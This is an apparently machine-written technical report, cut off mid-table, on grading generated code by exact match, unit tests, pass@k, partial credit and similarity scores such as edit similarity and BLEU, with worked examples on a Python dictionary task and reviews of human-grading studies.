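# Grading generated code by similarity, with embeddings and code models, instead of by running it

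## How exact match and tests grade generated code

Code generation means turning a description in ordinary language into a working program. Large language models now generate a lot of code, and anyone who trains, compares or buys such a model needs to grade its programs. Programmers can rate them by hand, but that is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use automatic grades. Exact match, the simplest, compares the text of the generated program with the text of a known solution. Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the results. Both methods usually give a program with one small mistake the same zero as a nonsensical one.

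Grading by similarity is meant to do better in those cases. A neural network takes in the program, often with a known solution, and produces a number that reflects how close the program came. Researchers often check these grades against test results, so it helps to know first what a test result is and how far to trust it.

In this report, a *reference solution* is a program that solves the task, usually one that a person wrote for the purpose. A *candidate* is the generated program being graded.

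### One task and four programs

Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, a study of automatic code grades from the software company JetBrains, use a small Python task to make a point about failing code. The task is "Get rid of None values in dictionary d". A Python dictionary stores values under keys, so `{'a': 1, 'b': None}` holds 1 under `a` and, under `b`, the special value `None`, which stands for "nothing here". A reference solution fits on one line:

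```python
{k: v for k, v in d.items() if v is not None}
```

It keeps every key whose value is something other than `None`. Now suppose that a model has produced four candidates:

```python
# A
{k: v for k, v in d.items() if v}
# B
list(d.values())
# C
{k: v for k, v in d.items() if v is None}
# D
dict(filter(lambda kv: kv[1] is not None, d.items()))
```

A is nearly right. Its condition, `if v`, drops `None`, but it also drops 0 and the empty string, because Python treats them as false. B discards the keys and keeps the `None` values, so it is useless for this task. C differs from the reference by only four characters, but it keeps exactly what it should remove. D is correct but uses a different method. A and B are modelled on a pair in *Out of the BLEU*, where the near miss printed its dictionary instead of returning it. C and D are not from that paper.

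### Exact match

The exact-match grade is 1 if the candidate's text equals the reference solution's text and 0 otherwise. All four candidates get 0. That grade is reasonable for B and C, but D is correct and gets 0 because it uses `filter`. A copy of the reference solution with `k` renamed to `key` would also get 0.

Adding more reference solutions would give only a limited improvement. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) argues that no grade based on matching can cover the large and complex space of programs that do the same thing as the reference. Even a tiny task can have more than one good solution. In an example from *Learning to Mine Aligned Code and Natural Language Pairs from Stack Overflow* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2018), a programmer asks how to remove duplicates from a list, and the replies contain two good solutions, only one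 of which needs an extra module.

An exact match score of 1 means the generated code is correct, provided the reference is correct, but a score of 0 is very weak evidence that the code is wrong. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) reports that GPT-4 matched the reference on 5.5% of the tasks in the HumanEval benchmark and passed the tests on 66.5%.

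### Unit tests

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs a program on one fixed input and compares the result with the right answer. Researchers use a set of these tests to measure *functional correctness*, which is whether a program does what the task asks. A generated program usually counts as correct only if it passes every test. Chen and colleagues defend this approach partly on the grounds that software teams commonly require new code to pass its tests before they accept it.

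For the dictionary task, take three inputs: one with an ordinary value, one with a zero, and an empty dictionary.

| Program | `{'a': 1, 'b': None}` | `{'a': 0, 'b': None}` | `{}` | Passes every test | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | `{'a': 1}` | `{'a': 0}` | `{}` | yes | 1 |
| A | `{'a': 1}`, pass | `{}`, fail | `{}`, pass | no | 0 |
| B | `[1, None]`, fail | `[0, None]`, fail | `[]`, fail | no | 0 |
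| C | `{'b': None}`, fail | `{'b': None}`, fail | `{}`, pass | no | 0 |
| D | `{'a': 1}`, pass | `{'a': 0}`, pass | `{}`, pass | yes | 0 |

Only D passes all three tests, which corrects the failing grade it wrongly got from exact match. The tests also give A the same failing grade as B and C. C passes one test, but only because an empty dictionary contains nothing to filter wrongly.

A fails only on the input with the zero. Without that input, A would pass every test, and a benchmark would count it as correct. "Functionally correct" in a results table therefore means "passed these tests", and wrong programs can pass when the tests cover too little. HumanEval+ keeps HumanEval's tasks and adds tests to catch more of these programs.

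Tests can also reject correct code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving generated code, reports that OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. OpenAI looked at tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct submissions. That percentage applies only to the audited tasks, not to the whole benchmark.

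### pass@k

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a correct program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. The standard way to report this is *pass@k*, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled candidates passes all tests. The obvious procedure would be to draw k candidates for each task and see whether any passes, but Chen and colleagues point out that the result can vary a lot from run to run. They instead draw a larger number n of candidates, count the number c that pass, and compute

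pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator counts every possible set of k candidates from the n samples. The numerator counts the sets that contain nothing but failures. Their ratio is the chance of drawing only failures, and one minus that is the chance of at least one success. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

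Suppose a model writes ten programs for the dictionary task and three pass, so n = 10 and c = 3. For k = 1:

pass@1 = 1 − C(7, 1) / C(10, 1) = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30

For k = 5:

pass@5 = 1 − C(7, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92

If fewer than k of the samples fail, no all-failure set exists and the estimate is exactly 1.

Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@5 directly from the fraction of samples that pass is biased, giving a result that is too low on average. If three of ten programs pass, this method puts the chance of five failures in a row at 0.7 to the fifth power, which gives a pass@5 of about 0.83. The bias arises because the calculation assumes that the same failing program can be drawn more than once.

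The formula needs at least k samples per task. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026), which still uses the formula unchanged, reports no pass@10 figure for one of its runs because that run had only five samples per task. Small samples also give rough estimates. With ten samples and a true pass rate of 0.3, the standard error of pass@1 for a single task is about 0.14. Averaging over a whole benchmark reduces this error enough to make the score usable.

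It is easy to read too much into a high pass@k at large k. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best of k samples, picked by an oracle that already knows the tests, but a programmer without tests has no such oracle. Pass@k also doesn't measure how reliably a model solves a task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 97% of the HumanEval+ tasks at least once in five attempts, and 88% all five times.

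### HumanEval, MBPP and CoNaLa

Three datasets come up constantly in the research on similarity grading.

Chen and colleagues wrote the 164 Python tasks in HumanEval by hand because the models had trained on much of GitHub, the code-hosting site, where solutions to published problems are easy to find. Each task has a function signature, a description, a reference solution and tests, with an average of 7.7 tests per task.

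*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). It has 974 short Python tasks written by crowdworkers, each with a reference solution and three tests.

CoNaLa pairs short English requests with Python snippets from Stack Overflow. Yin and colleagues devised the collection method, and Evtikhiev and Sokolov count 2,879 examples in the curated set, most of them a single line. The examples have reference snippets but no tests.

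Some of the MBPP tasks were poorly specified. One was to find the number of squares in a rectangle, with no further detail, and in others the tests required behaviour that nobody would guess from the description. Austin and colleagues cleaned up a subset by hand, ending with 426 tasks. On 100 tasks that appear in both versions, the same model's score rose from 63% to 79%, so the 16-point gain came from changes to the tasks and their tests.

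The first scores on both benchmarks are now out of date. In 2021, Chen and colleagues introduced HumanEval together with OpenAI's Codex model, which solved 28.8% of the tasks with one sample per task and 70.2% with 100. On MBPP, the best model that Austin and colleagues tried without further training solved 59.6% of the tasks, where a task counted as solved if any of 80 samples passed.

Current models score close to the maximum on HumanEval+. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports single-attempt scores between 90.7% and 95.2% for eight of them, with Claude Opus 5 at the top and GPT-6 Astra half a point behind. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested 21 somewhat older models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on MBPP. The best MBPP score was 86.2%, compared with 97.4% on the Python part of HumanEval-X, a multilingual edition of HumanEval. Given the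 history of the MBPP tasks, the benchmark itself may account for some of that gap.

Models still write code that fails, especially when they have to build a whole repository, meaning a complete multi-file software project. *E2E-SWE* (2026) includes results for 13 models on NL2Repo-Bench, which tests this. Claude Opus 5 fully solved 22.1% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5 solved 19.2%, and every other model solved less than 15%.

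### What it takes to run the code

Testing needs much more than exact match, which needs only two strings of text. To begin with, a person has to write the tests, or at least check them, and the zero in the dictionary example shows the care this takes.

The next requirement is a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad program can do no damage. Chen and colleagues treat generated code as a security risk because it is often wrong and because the public code that models learn from includes malicious programs. They ran their candidates under gVisor, which separates a program from the host machine by emulating the host's resources. Firewall rules blocked all network traffic except what the experiment needed. Simpler setups are common for small tasks. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) used separate Python processes with a limit of 15 seconds per test. Some time limit is necessary because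 a candidate may loop forever.

The program also needs an environment with the right language version, libraries, and any variables or files it uses. Snippets are awkward to run because they may depend on other code. Yin and colleagues labelled 527 Python snippets by hand and marked separate "context" code, such as import statements and variable definitions, for 37% of them. Setting up the environment for a whole repository is a substantial task. *E2E-SWE* started each run of NL2Repo-Bench from an image with every dependency installed, and cut the network connection so that the models could not download a public implementation of what they had to build.

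Running tests can also take a lot of computing time. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per HumanEval task, which comes to 32,800 programs and roughly 250,000 individual checks for each model and setting.

Once all this is in place, the grades are stable. *One Success Isn't Reliability* describes regrading 3,280 programs on a new system image and getting the same verdict every time. But a model can still lose points because of the tooling around the tests. In the same experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed two tasks because it called a reporting tool when it should have returned code.

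The setup work is mostly done for Python exercises, and anyone can download it, but for other code it often hasn't been done. *MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research arm of the engineering company Bosch, gives the examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and COBOL, an old business language. It says that few people write and share tests for either, and that automated testing tools may not exist. Closed company codebases are also hard to test, because the documentation a test writer would need stays inside the company. Bosch has an interest in making this complaint, since *MATCH* presents a grading method that doesn't use tests. But the complaint is plausible, and Evtikhiev and Sokolov had made much the same one in 2022, when they said that every new language or domain needs its own hand-made evaluation.

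Anyone who wanted to grade code on CoNaLa's 500 test examples by running it would first have to write 500 sets of tests and supply the missing variables and imports for many of the examples.

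## Deciding whether failing code deserves partial credit

Candidates A and B both fail the tests for the dictionary task, so both normally get 0, but most programmers would rather have A. Whether the grade should reflect that preference depends on what the grade is for.

If the program will run without anyone reading it first, the grade should measure correctness, and A is wrong because it deletes zeros. If a programmer will read and finish the program, the remaining effort matters more, and A only needs a longer condition. A team training a model may instead want to know whether the new version is better than the last one. A model that writes A has probably learned more about dictionaries than one that writes B, even though neither program passes.

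### How programmers rated failing code

Most of the direct evidence for partial credit concerns effort. In the main study, *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2023), Dibia, Fourney and colleagues at Microsoft Research asked professional programmers to rate generated solutions to HumanEval tasks. The solutions came from two versions of CodeGen and three of Codex, all now very old. The researchers excluded three of the 49 programmers for answering unusually fast and doing worse than chance at telling right code from wrong, which left 46 people and 552 ratings of 290 programs.

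Each programmer worked through 12 tasks. For each task, they saw the description, the tests, the reference solution and the generated program, without being told which program was which. They first judged whether the two programs did the same thing, which the researchers used as a rating of accuracy. They then learned which program the model had written, and rated how useful it would be as a starting point, which the researchers called its value, and how much effort it would take to correct. All the answers were on a five-point scale. Most programs got ratings from two people, which the researchers averaged.

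Of the 77 programs that passed the tests, 75 scored 3 ("somewhat useful") or more, but so did 90 of the 213 that failed (42%). In one of the paper's examples, a program for counting even and odd numbers failed its tests, but programmers still found it useful because they could fix it by taking an absolute value.

Value ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with ratings of perceived effort, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly. (A high effort rating meant that little work was left.) The correlation with perceived accuracy was 0.87, a statistically significant difference. Dibia and colleagues conclude that effort matters at least as much as accuracy. The 0.94 is probably too high, though, because the same person answered both questions within a few minutes, with the reference solution on the screen, and nobody timed an actual repair.

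The 42% also shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how often failing code is useful in ordinary work. For the largest model, test results matched a measure of textual similarity on about 70% of the HumanEval tasks, where passing programs looked like the reference solution and failing ones did not. To focus on the disagreements, the researchers took 20 tasks where the model's program passed but looked different, 20 where it failed but looked similar, and 20 where the two measures agreed. Disagreements therefore made up two thirds of the sample, but only about 30% of all the tasks. Failing programs that look like the reference are likely to include useful ones, so a random sample would probably have given a lower figure.

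The result is also dated because the study used older models. Nearly three quarters of the programs in the study failed, while current models seldom fail on tasks this simple, and the failures that remain may be of a different kind. The study still shows that programmers can find value in failing code, and that their opinion of it depends heavily on how much work they think it still needs.

### Edit similarity and a combined score

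Asking programmers is slow, so Dibia and colleagues looked for an automatic grade that would pick out the useful failures. One option was *edit similarity*. It starts from the edit distance between the candidate and the reference solution, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Then

edit similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

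The reference solution for the dictionary task has 45 characters. Candidate A lacks ` is not None`, which is 12 characters counting the spaces, and candidate C lacks `not `, which is 4.

A: 1 − 12/45 = 0.73

C: 1 − 4/45 = 0.91

C does the opposite of the task but gets the highest grade of the four candidates. D, the only correct one, gets 0.19 because it uses `filter` and so shares little text with the reference.

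The study's data show the same weakness in a milder form. Edit similarity had a correlation of 0.48 with value, compared with about 0.61 for the plain test result and 0.36 for BLEU, an older score that counts shared word sequences. The test result also correlated more strongly with perceived effort than edit similarity did, although edit similarity is supposed to measure how much of the text has to change. The reason may be that edit distance doesn't count the work of finding the error. In Candidate C, typing the missing `not` takes a second, but somebody first has to notice that it is missing.

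Low edit similarity is decent evidence that a failing program is no use. Programs that failed the tests and had below-median similarity mostly got low value ratings. High similarity is a much weaker guide, because the ratings for failing programs above the median were spread across the scale.

Dibia and colleagues combined the two measures:

combined score = min(1, PASS + edit similarity)

PASS is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A passing program scores 1 even if it looks nothing like the reference, because correct code is no more correct for resembling it. A failing program's score is its edit similarity to the reference.

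| Candidate | Edit distance | Edit similarity | PASS | Combined score | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 2 of 3 |
| B | 41 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 of 3 |
| C | 4 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 | 1 of 3 |
| D | 43 | 0.19 | 1 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |

The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with value, about 14% higher than the test result alone. It fully corrects D's grade but does not improve the order of A and C.

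The researchers call the formula a first attempt. They chose it after looking at how the ratings were distributed and then measured it on the same ratings, so the 0.70 still needs to be checked on new data. The sampling may also have raised that figure, because the formula can only improve on the test result for failing programs, and the study deliberately included many failing programs that resembled the reference.

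### Counting the tests that pass

When tests exist, a simpler form of partial credit is the *pass ratio*, the share of a task's tests that a candidate passes. A gets 2/3, C gets 1/3 and B gets 0, which puts the three failures in a sensible order. The pass ratio depends on behaviour, so C's resemblance to the reference doesn't raise its score.

The fraction of tests passed depends on which tests the author happened to write, even when the code and the effort needed to fix it stay the same. If the test with the ordinary value were missing, A and C would tie at one test out of two. Adding three tests with an empty string, an empty list and `False` as values would lower A's score from 2/3 to 2/6.

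Benchmarks built on whole repositories now often report a pass ratio next to the all-or-nothing result. They usually focus on "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail on the original code and should pass once the work is done. *SWE-EVO* (2025), which asks models to carry out long software upgrades, has tasks with thousands of tests, so a single pass or fail result loses a lot of information. Its partial score, Fix Rate, gives a model credit for the fail-to-pass tests it gets to pass and penalises it for breaking things that used to work. The paper warns that Fix Rate doesn't measure code quality or maintainability. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gives credit for each group of requirements that the final code meets, which keeps one heavily tested requirement from dominating the grade.

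The way researchers average pass ratios can also change the result. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for coding agents, pools the tests from all its tasks. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, averages the per-task ratios. Suppose a model passes all 98 tests on one task and neither of the 2 tests on another. Pooling gives 98%, and averaging by task gives 50%. A reader who sees only "partial completion" in a results table can't tell which method produced the number.

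All of these scores inherit the faults of the tests. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repository tasks that it had earlier recommended, and estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because the tests reject correct code and some because they accept incomplete fixes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes written by coding agents, found that for most of the merged fixes, the tests that came with them also passed on the unfixed code, so a program that changed nothing would have a pass ratio of 1 on those tests.

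### Progress that all-or-nothing grades can hide

People who train models have a different reason to want partial credit. A model can improve steadily for months while its pass rate stays near zero, and then the pass rate can rise sharply.

This argument comes from a dispute over "emergent abilities", which small language models seem to lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, a token being a short piece of text that the model writes in one step, and suppose the model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p).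 For an answer of 20 tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

Raising accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the errors but raises the exact-match score only from 1% to 12%. Most of the improvement in that score comes after accuracy passes 0.90. Errors in real answers are not independent, as the paper acknowledges, and tests accept many different texts. Pass rates can still behave similarly, because a single wrong condition can fail an entire program.

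Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got bigger, but when the researchers counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. They also found that in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. The jump in arithmetic accuracy also disappeared without partial credit when they used many more test questions, which showed that even the small models had some accuracy and that it rose smoothly with size.

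Later work suggests that some jumps in performance are real, which Schaeffer and colleagues had never ruled out. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous scores, such as the probability the model gave the right answer. Performance still began to rise sharply at a particular point in training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes a later experiment that complicates both positions. Researchers trained many copies of the same small model from different random starting points. Near the critical size, some copies succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The share of successful copies rose gradually with size, but each copy could still show a jump.

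Berti and colleagues also object to the partial-credit score itself. If a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724, only one token is wrong, so it gets nearly full marks for an answer that is off by 7,000. Candidate C gets its 0.91 in the same way. A score that rises smoothly also may not help much in predicting when the model will start getting things right. On a word-unscrambling task, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of wrong tokens was not strongly correlated with exact match, which is probably what people care about.

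Lewis gives a recent example of what partial credit can add when grading code. A coding agent is a language model that can open and edit files and run commands, and its harness is the surrounding software that decides what the model sees. Lewis changed the harness and kept the model the same. On 183 tasks from FeatureBench, the average pass ratio rose from 10.5% to 19.6%, while the number of complete solutions went from 2 to 3. The improvement in pass ratio was statistically significant, but counting only complete solutions could not have separated the two versions. A user waiting for a finished feature would hardly have noticed the improvement.

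Robotics researchers have gone further with partial credit. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents that act in the physical world, progress scores can reveal a difference between two robot controllers in fewer trials than success rates can. The review leaves open whether this also works for agents that write code.

### Code that passes and still needs work

If the grade is supposed to measure the effort left, giving passing code the top score is also a problem, because that code can still need a lot of work.

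METR, which evaluates AI models, had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its *Research Update* (2025) reports that 38% of the attempts passed the project developers' own tests. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, including 4 that had passed, and judged that none could go into the project without changes. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had problems with documentation and with formatting or type checks, and one didn't implement the core function correctly.

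The reviewers also estimated how long a person would need to fix each submission, which is a fairly direct measure of the work left. The average was 42 minutes overall and 26 for passing submissions, which implies about 48 for failing ones. The original developers took 78 minutes on average to do the tasks from scratch. If the estimates are right, even failing code saved some time, and passing code still left about a third of the work. But METR calls the estimates very rough, and the reviewers could see the human solution, which a developer working on a new task could not.

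In a later, larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, without being told whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR scaled the models' results to allow for this noise. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the code and failure to solve the problem.

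METR also asked the maintainers for a kind of partial credit, a rating from 0 to 100% of how close each change was to being acceptable. The human-written changes averaged about 90%, which suggests that some rejections came down to taste. But counting every change rated above 80% as a success hardly changed the models' results, so fussiness about the last few details doesn't seem to explain them.

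The agents in the study had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human developer normally would, and METR doesn't claim they couldn't have done so. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the proportion may well be different now.

These results look very different from those of Dibia and colleagues, who found that nearly all passing code had value. The two groups of programmers were answering different questions, and a short function can be a useful starting point even if a maintainer would not accept it into a large project. Still, these results mean that the combined score, which gives every passing program full marks, is a poor measure of the remaining effort when a task is bigger than a single function.

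The maintainers also looked at 31 failed changes, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid solution for only one task. The sample is small and comes from a benchmark whose creators had already tried to remove unfair tests, and OpenAI's audits found far more problems in the tasks it examined. Still, the result suggests that when tests are reasonably good, most failing code is wrong. The argument for partial credit therefore has to rest on the work that failing code saves or the progress it reveals.

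### The case against partial credit

A nearly correct program can do more harm than one that is badly wrong. Suppose a shop uses the dictionary code to clean up its stock counts, and another part of the software then looks up a product by name. B returns a list, so the first lookup crashes. C discards every real count, so the first lookup fails too. A works until a product sells out and its count becomes 0. The product then disappears from the dictionary, and the shop may not find out for weeks. A scores well above B on edit similarity and pass ratio, but it may be the worst of the three if the grade is supposed to reflect the harm of using the code without reading it.

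The programmers who rated code for Dibia and colleagues would not easily notice this drawback, because they had the tests and a correct solution for comparison, which a programmer working on a new task doesn't have. These aids are more useful when the mistake is small.

Averaging partial credit can also mislead. Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues imagine two models with the same average BLEU score of 50 out of 100. Every program from the first model scores about 50, while half the programs from the second score 100 and the rest score 0. A score near 50 can mean the code is useless. In their example, the task is to join the strings `'a'`, `'b'` and `'c'`, and the model writes `set(['a','b','b'])`. They argue that the second model is better because it gives perfect code half the time. A pass rate would show this difference, which the average hides.

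Using the grade as a training target adds another risk. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) rewards a model in stages, and a program that runs and prints anything earns 0.6 out of 1 without passing any tests. The reward is meant to help a weak model get started, but it would be poorly suited to comparing finished programs.

Coding agents also weaken the case for partial credit. The models in the 2023 study produced one piece of code, and the programmer had to deal with any mistakes. The kind of agent Lewis describes runs the tests, edits the code and tests again. It would probably notice C's mistake the first time it ran the program on a non-empty dictionary and fix it, so partial credit would go to a first draft that no user receives.

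This works only if the agent can run the code and recognise a wrong answer. If none of its tests contained a zero, the agent would not fix A, however many repairs it made. Where similarity grading is most attractive, such as for company code with missing dependencies or languages with few shared tests, the agent may have little to check its work against. A person then still has to read and finish the code, so it is still worth measuring how much effort that would take.

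## Collecting human grades and testing a score against them

Researchers compare a similarity score with programmers' grades to find out whether it reflects how useful a program is. They should collect the grades before they choose the score. Otherwise they can easily settle on whichever score happens to fit, a risk that Dibia and colleagues ran with their combined score.

Much of the testing of scores against human grades still relies on a set of grades from 2022. Evtikhiev and Sokolov ran five code generators on the test part of CoNaLa, which has 500 reference snippets for 472 tasks, and asked programmers to grade the output. Three years later, Ghoummaid and colleagues used those grades as their measure of human preference.

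### Setting up the grading

The programmers graded each snippet on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the problem |
| 1 | Contains something relevant, but writing the code from scratch is easier |
| 2 | Useful, but needs large changes for its size |
| 3 | Helpful, and needs only a small change |
| 4 | Solves the problem |

Grades 1 to 3 depend on how much work is left, which is what partial credit usually tries to measure. In the dictionary example, A and C would probably both get a 3, because each needs only a few more characters. A grader who forgot about zeros would give A a 4.

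Graders saw one snippet at a time, picked at random from a pool of the five models' output and the reference solutions. The survey hid each snippet's source so that a model's fame couldn't raise its grades. Including the reference solutions also makes it easier to spot careless graders, who will give low grades to code that is known to work.

The pool held 2,860 snippets: 2,360 model outputs (five for each of the 472 tasks) and the 500 references. Later papers sometimes get this wrong, and *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) describes all 2,860 as model outputs. Including the references by mistake would make every similarity score look better than it is, since a reference matches itself perfectly and usually deserves a grade of 4.

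Sixteen software engineering researchers took part, and they could stop whenever they liked. Three had used Python for less than two years. Full-time developers might have graded differently.

Another design choice is whether graders can run the code. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, argue that people often misjudge code they have only read, and their grading platform runs every program and shows the result. Seeing the code run would help most graders catch C's mistake, but they would catch A's only if somebody tried a zero.

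### How many graders each snippet needs

Each model output got 4.49 grades on average. Evtikhiev and Sokolov considered this too few to judge single snippets. They cited machine translation research, according to which a stable grade needs at least 15 opinions.

Suppose, for illustration, that programmers' opinions of one snippet have a standard deviation of one grade. The average of 4.5 opinions then has a standard error of 0.47, so a snippet with an average of 2.5 could easily deserve a 2 or a 3. With 15 opinions, the standard error falls to 0.26. A model's average covers 472 snippets, so most of the individual errors cancel out. The researchers therefore compared whole models rather than single snippets.

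The simplest way to merge several grades into one is to take the average. *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark of complete software projects, averages its reviewers' scores for qualities such as readability and takes a majority vote on yes-or-no questions. Evtikhiev and Sokolov used the M-MSR algorithm, which estimates each grader's reliability from how often they agree with the others and gives reliable graders more weight.

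Any merged grade hides disagreement. An average of 2 may mean that everyone gave a 2, or that half the graders gave 0 and the other half 4. It therefore helps to publish the individual grades and to report how well they agree, often with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders give the same grade to 45% of snippets, and chance alone would produce 26%, kappa is (0.45 − 0.26)/(1 − 0.26), or about 0.26. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.26 across pairs of CoNaLa graders, which is low. Part of the reason may be that basic kappa treats grades of 3 and 4 as the same size of disagreement as grades of 0 and 4. A weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, suits a graded scale better.

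Noisy grades also limit how well any automatic score can appear to do. The CoNaLa graders disagree with one another, so even a perfectly accurate score could not fully match their grades.

### The text-overlap and syntax-based scores

Evtikhiev and Sokolov tested six scores. CrystalBLEU, the last in this table, came out at about the same time as their study, and Zhou and colleagues later tested it on the same grades.

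| Score | What it compares |
|---|---|
| BLEU | Sequences of one to four words, with a penalty for short candidates |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words that both programs contain in the same order, allowing gaps |
| METEOR | Words matched one to one, with a penalty if the matches are scattered |
| chrF | Sequences of one to six characters, ignoring spaces |
| CodeBLEU | BLEU (10%), a version of BLEU that gives more weight to keywords (10%), the syntax tree (40%) and the flow of data between variables (40%) |
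| RUBY | Graphs of how parts of the program depend on each other; failing that, syntax trees; failing that, words |
| CrystalBLEU | The same as BLEU, but ignoring the 500 most common word sequences |

A syntax tree is the nested structure that a language's grammar gives a program, such as a condition inside a loop inside a function. CrystalBLEU leaves out common sequences because nearly all programs in a language share them, so a match on them is weak evidence that two programs are similar.

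BLEU shows how the text-overlap scores work. Count every name, keyword and punctuation mark as one word. The reference solution for the dictionary task then has 20 words, and candidate C, which lacks `not`, has 19. BLEU starts with the share of C's word sequences that also occur in the reference:

- single words: 19 of 19
- two-word sequences: 17 of 18 (the exception is `is None`)
- three-word sequences: 15 of 17
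- four-word sequences: 14 of 16

Multiplying the four shares and taking the fourth root gives 0.924. Because C is shorter than the reference, BLEU also applies a penalty of e^(1 − 20/19), or 0.949.

BLEU = 0.949 × 0.924 = 0.88

The same calculation gives A 0.80 and D 0.23. B gets 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, although many versions of BLEU adjust the formula to avoid such zeros. Like edit similarity, BLEU mistakenly ranks C highest and gives D a low score.

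### Comparing whole models

The five CoNaLa models were a simple baseline, three versions of a generator called TranX, and OpenAI's Codex. All are now very old. The table shows their average human grades and four of the six scores, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Baseline | TranX | TranX, pretrained | TranX, pretrained and reranked | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human grade | 8.7 | 26.7 | 35.2 | 40.1 | 59.9 |
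| chrF | 17.5 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 42.8 |
| BLEU | 12.4 | 28.6 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| CodeBLEU | 31.0 | 33.0 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 46.6 |
| RUBY | 43.3 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 46.3 | 57.7 |

Programmers grade Codex far higher than the best version of TranX, but the two have almost the same BLEU score. The baseline and plain TranX have similar RUBY scores, even though programmers grade plain TranX three times as high.

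Some gaps between models come down to luck in which tasks the test set contains. *Paired bootstrap resampling* estimates how much luck could matter:

1. Draw 472 tasks at random from the 472 in the test set, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Score both models on this new set.
3. Repeat 1,000 times and count how often each model wins.

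If one model scores higher in at least 95% of the draws, the researchers call the difference statistically significant. The comparison is "paired" because both models are scored on the same tasks in each draw, so a draw with many easy tasks helps both. Unlike tests that need a separate score for every snippet, this method also works for BLEU, which adds up its counts over the whole test set before dividing.

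When Evtikhiev and Sokolov ran this procedure on the human grades, they found significant differences between the five models in all ten pairs. The results from ChrF, ROUGE-L and METEOR matched the human results on every pair, while those from BLEU, CodeBLEU and RUBY each differed on at least one.

Ten pairs are too few to show how large a gap in scores has to be to be meaningful. The researchers therefore built synthetic models, a technique they took from a study of code summaries. They replaced the worst-graded 1% of one model's snippets with the best-graded snippets that any model had written for the same tasks. They repeated this for larger shares, up to 30%, and also made worse models by doing the reverse. This produced about 80 models and 3,300 pairs without any new grading, because every snippet already had a grade.

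For each pair of models, they checked whether the score and the human grades gave the same result: one model is better, the other is better, or there is no significant difference. The table's last two columns cover only pairs whose scores differ significantly.

| Score | Disagreement with humans, all pairs | Gap of 2 to 5 points | Gap of 5 to 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
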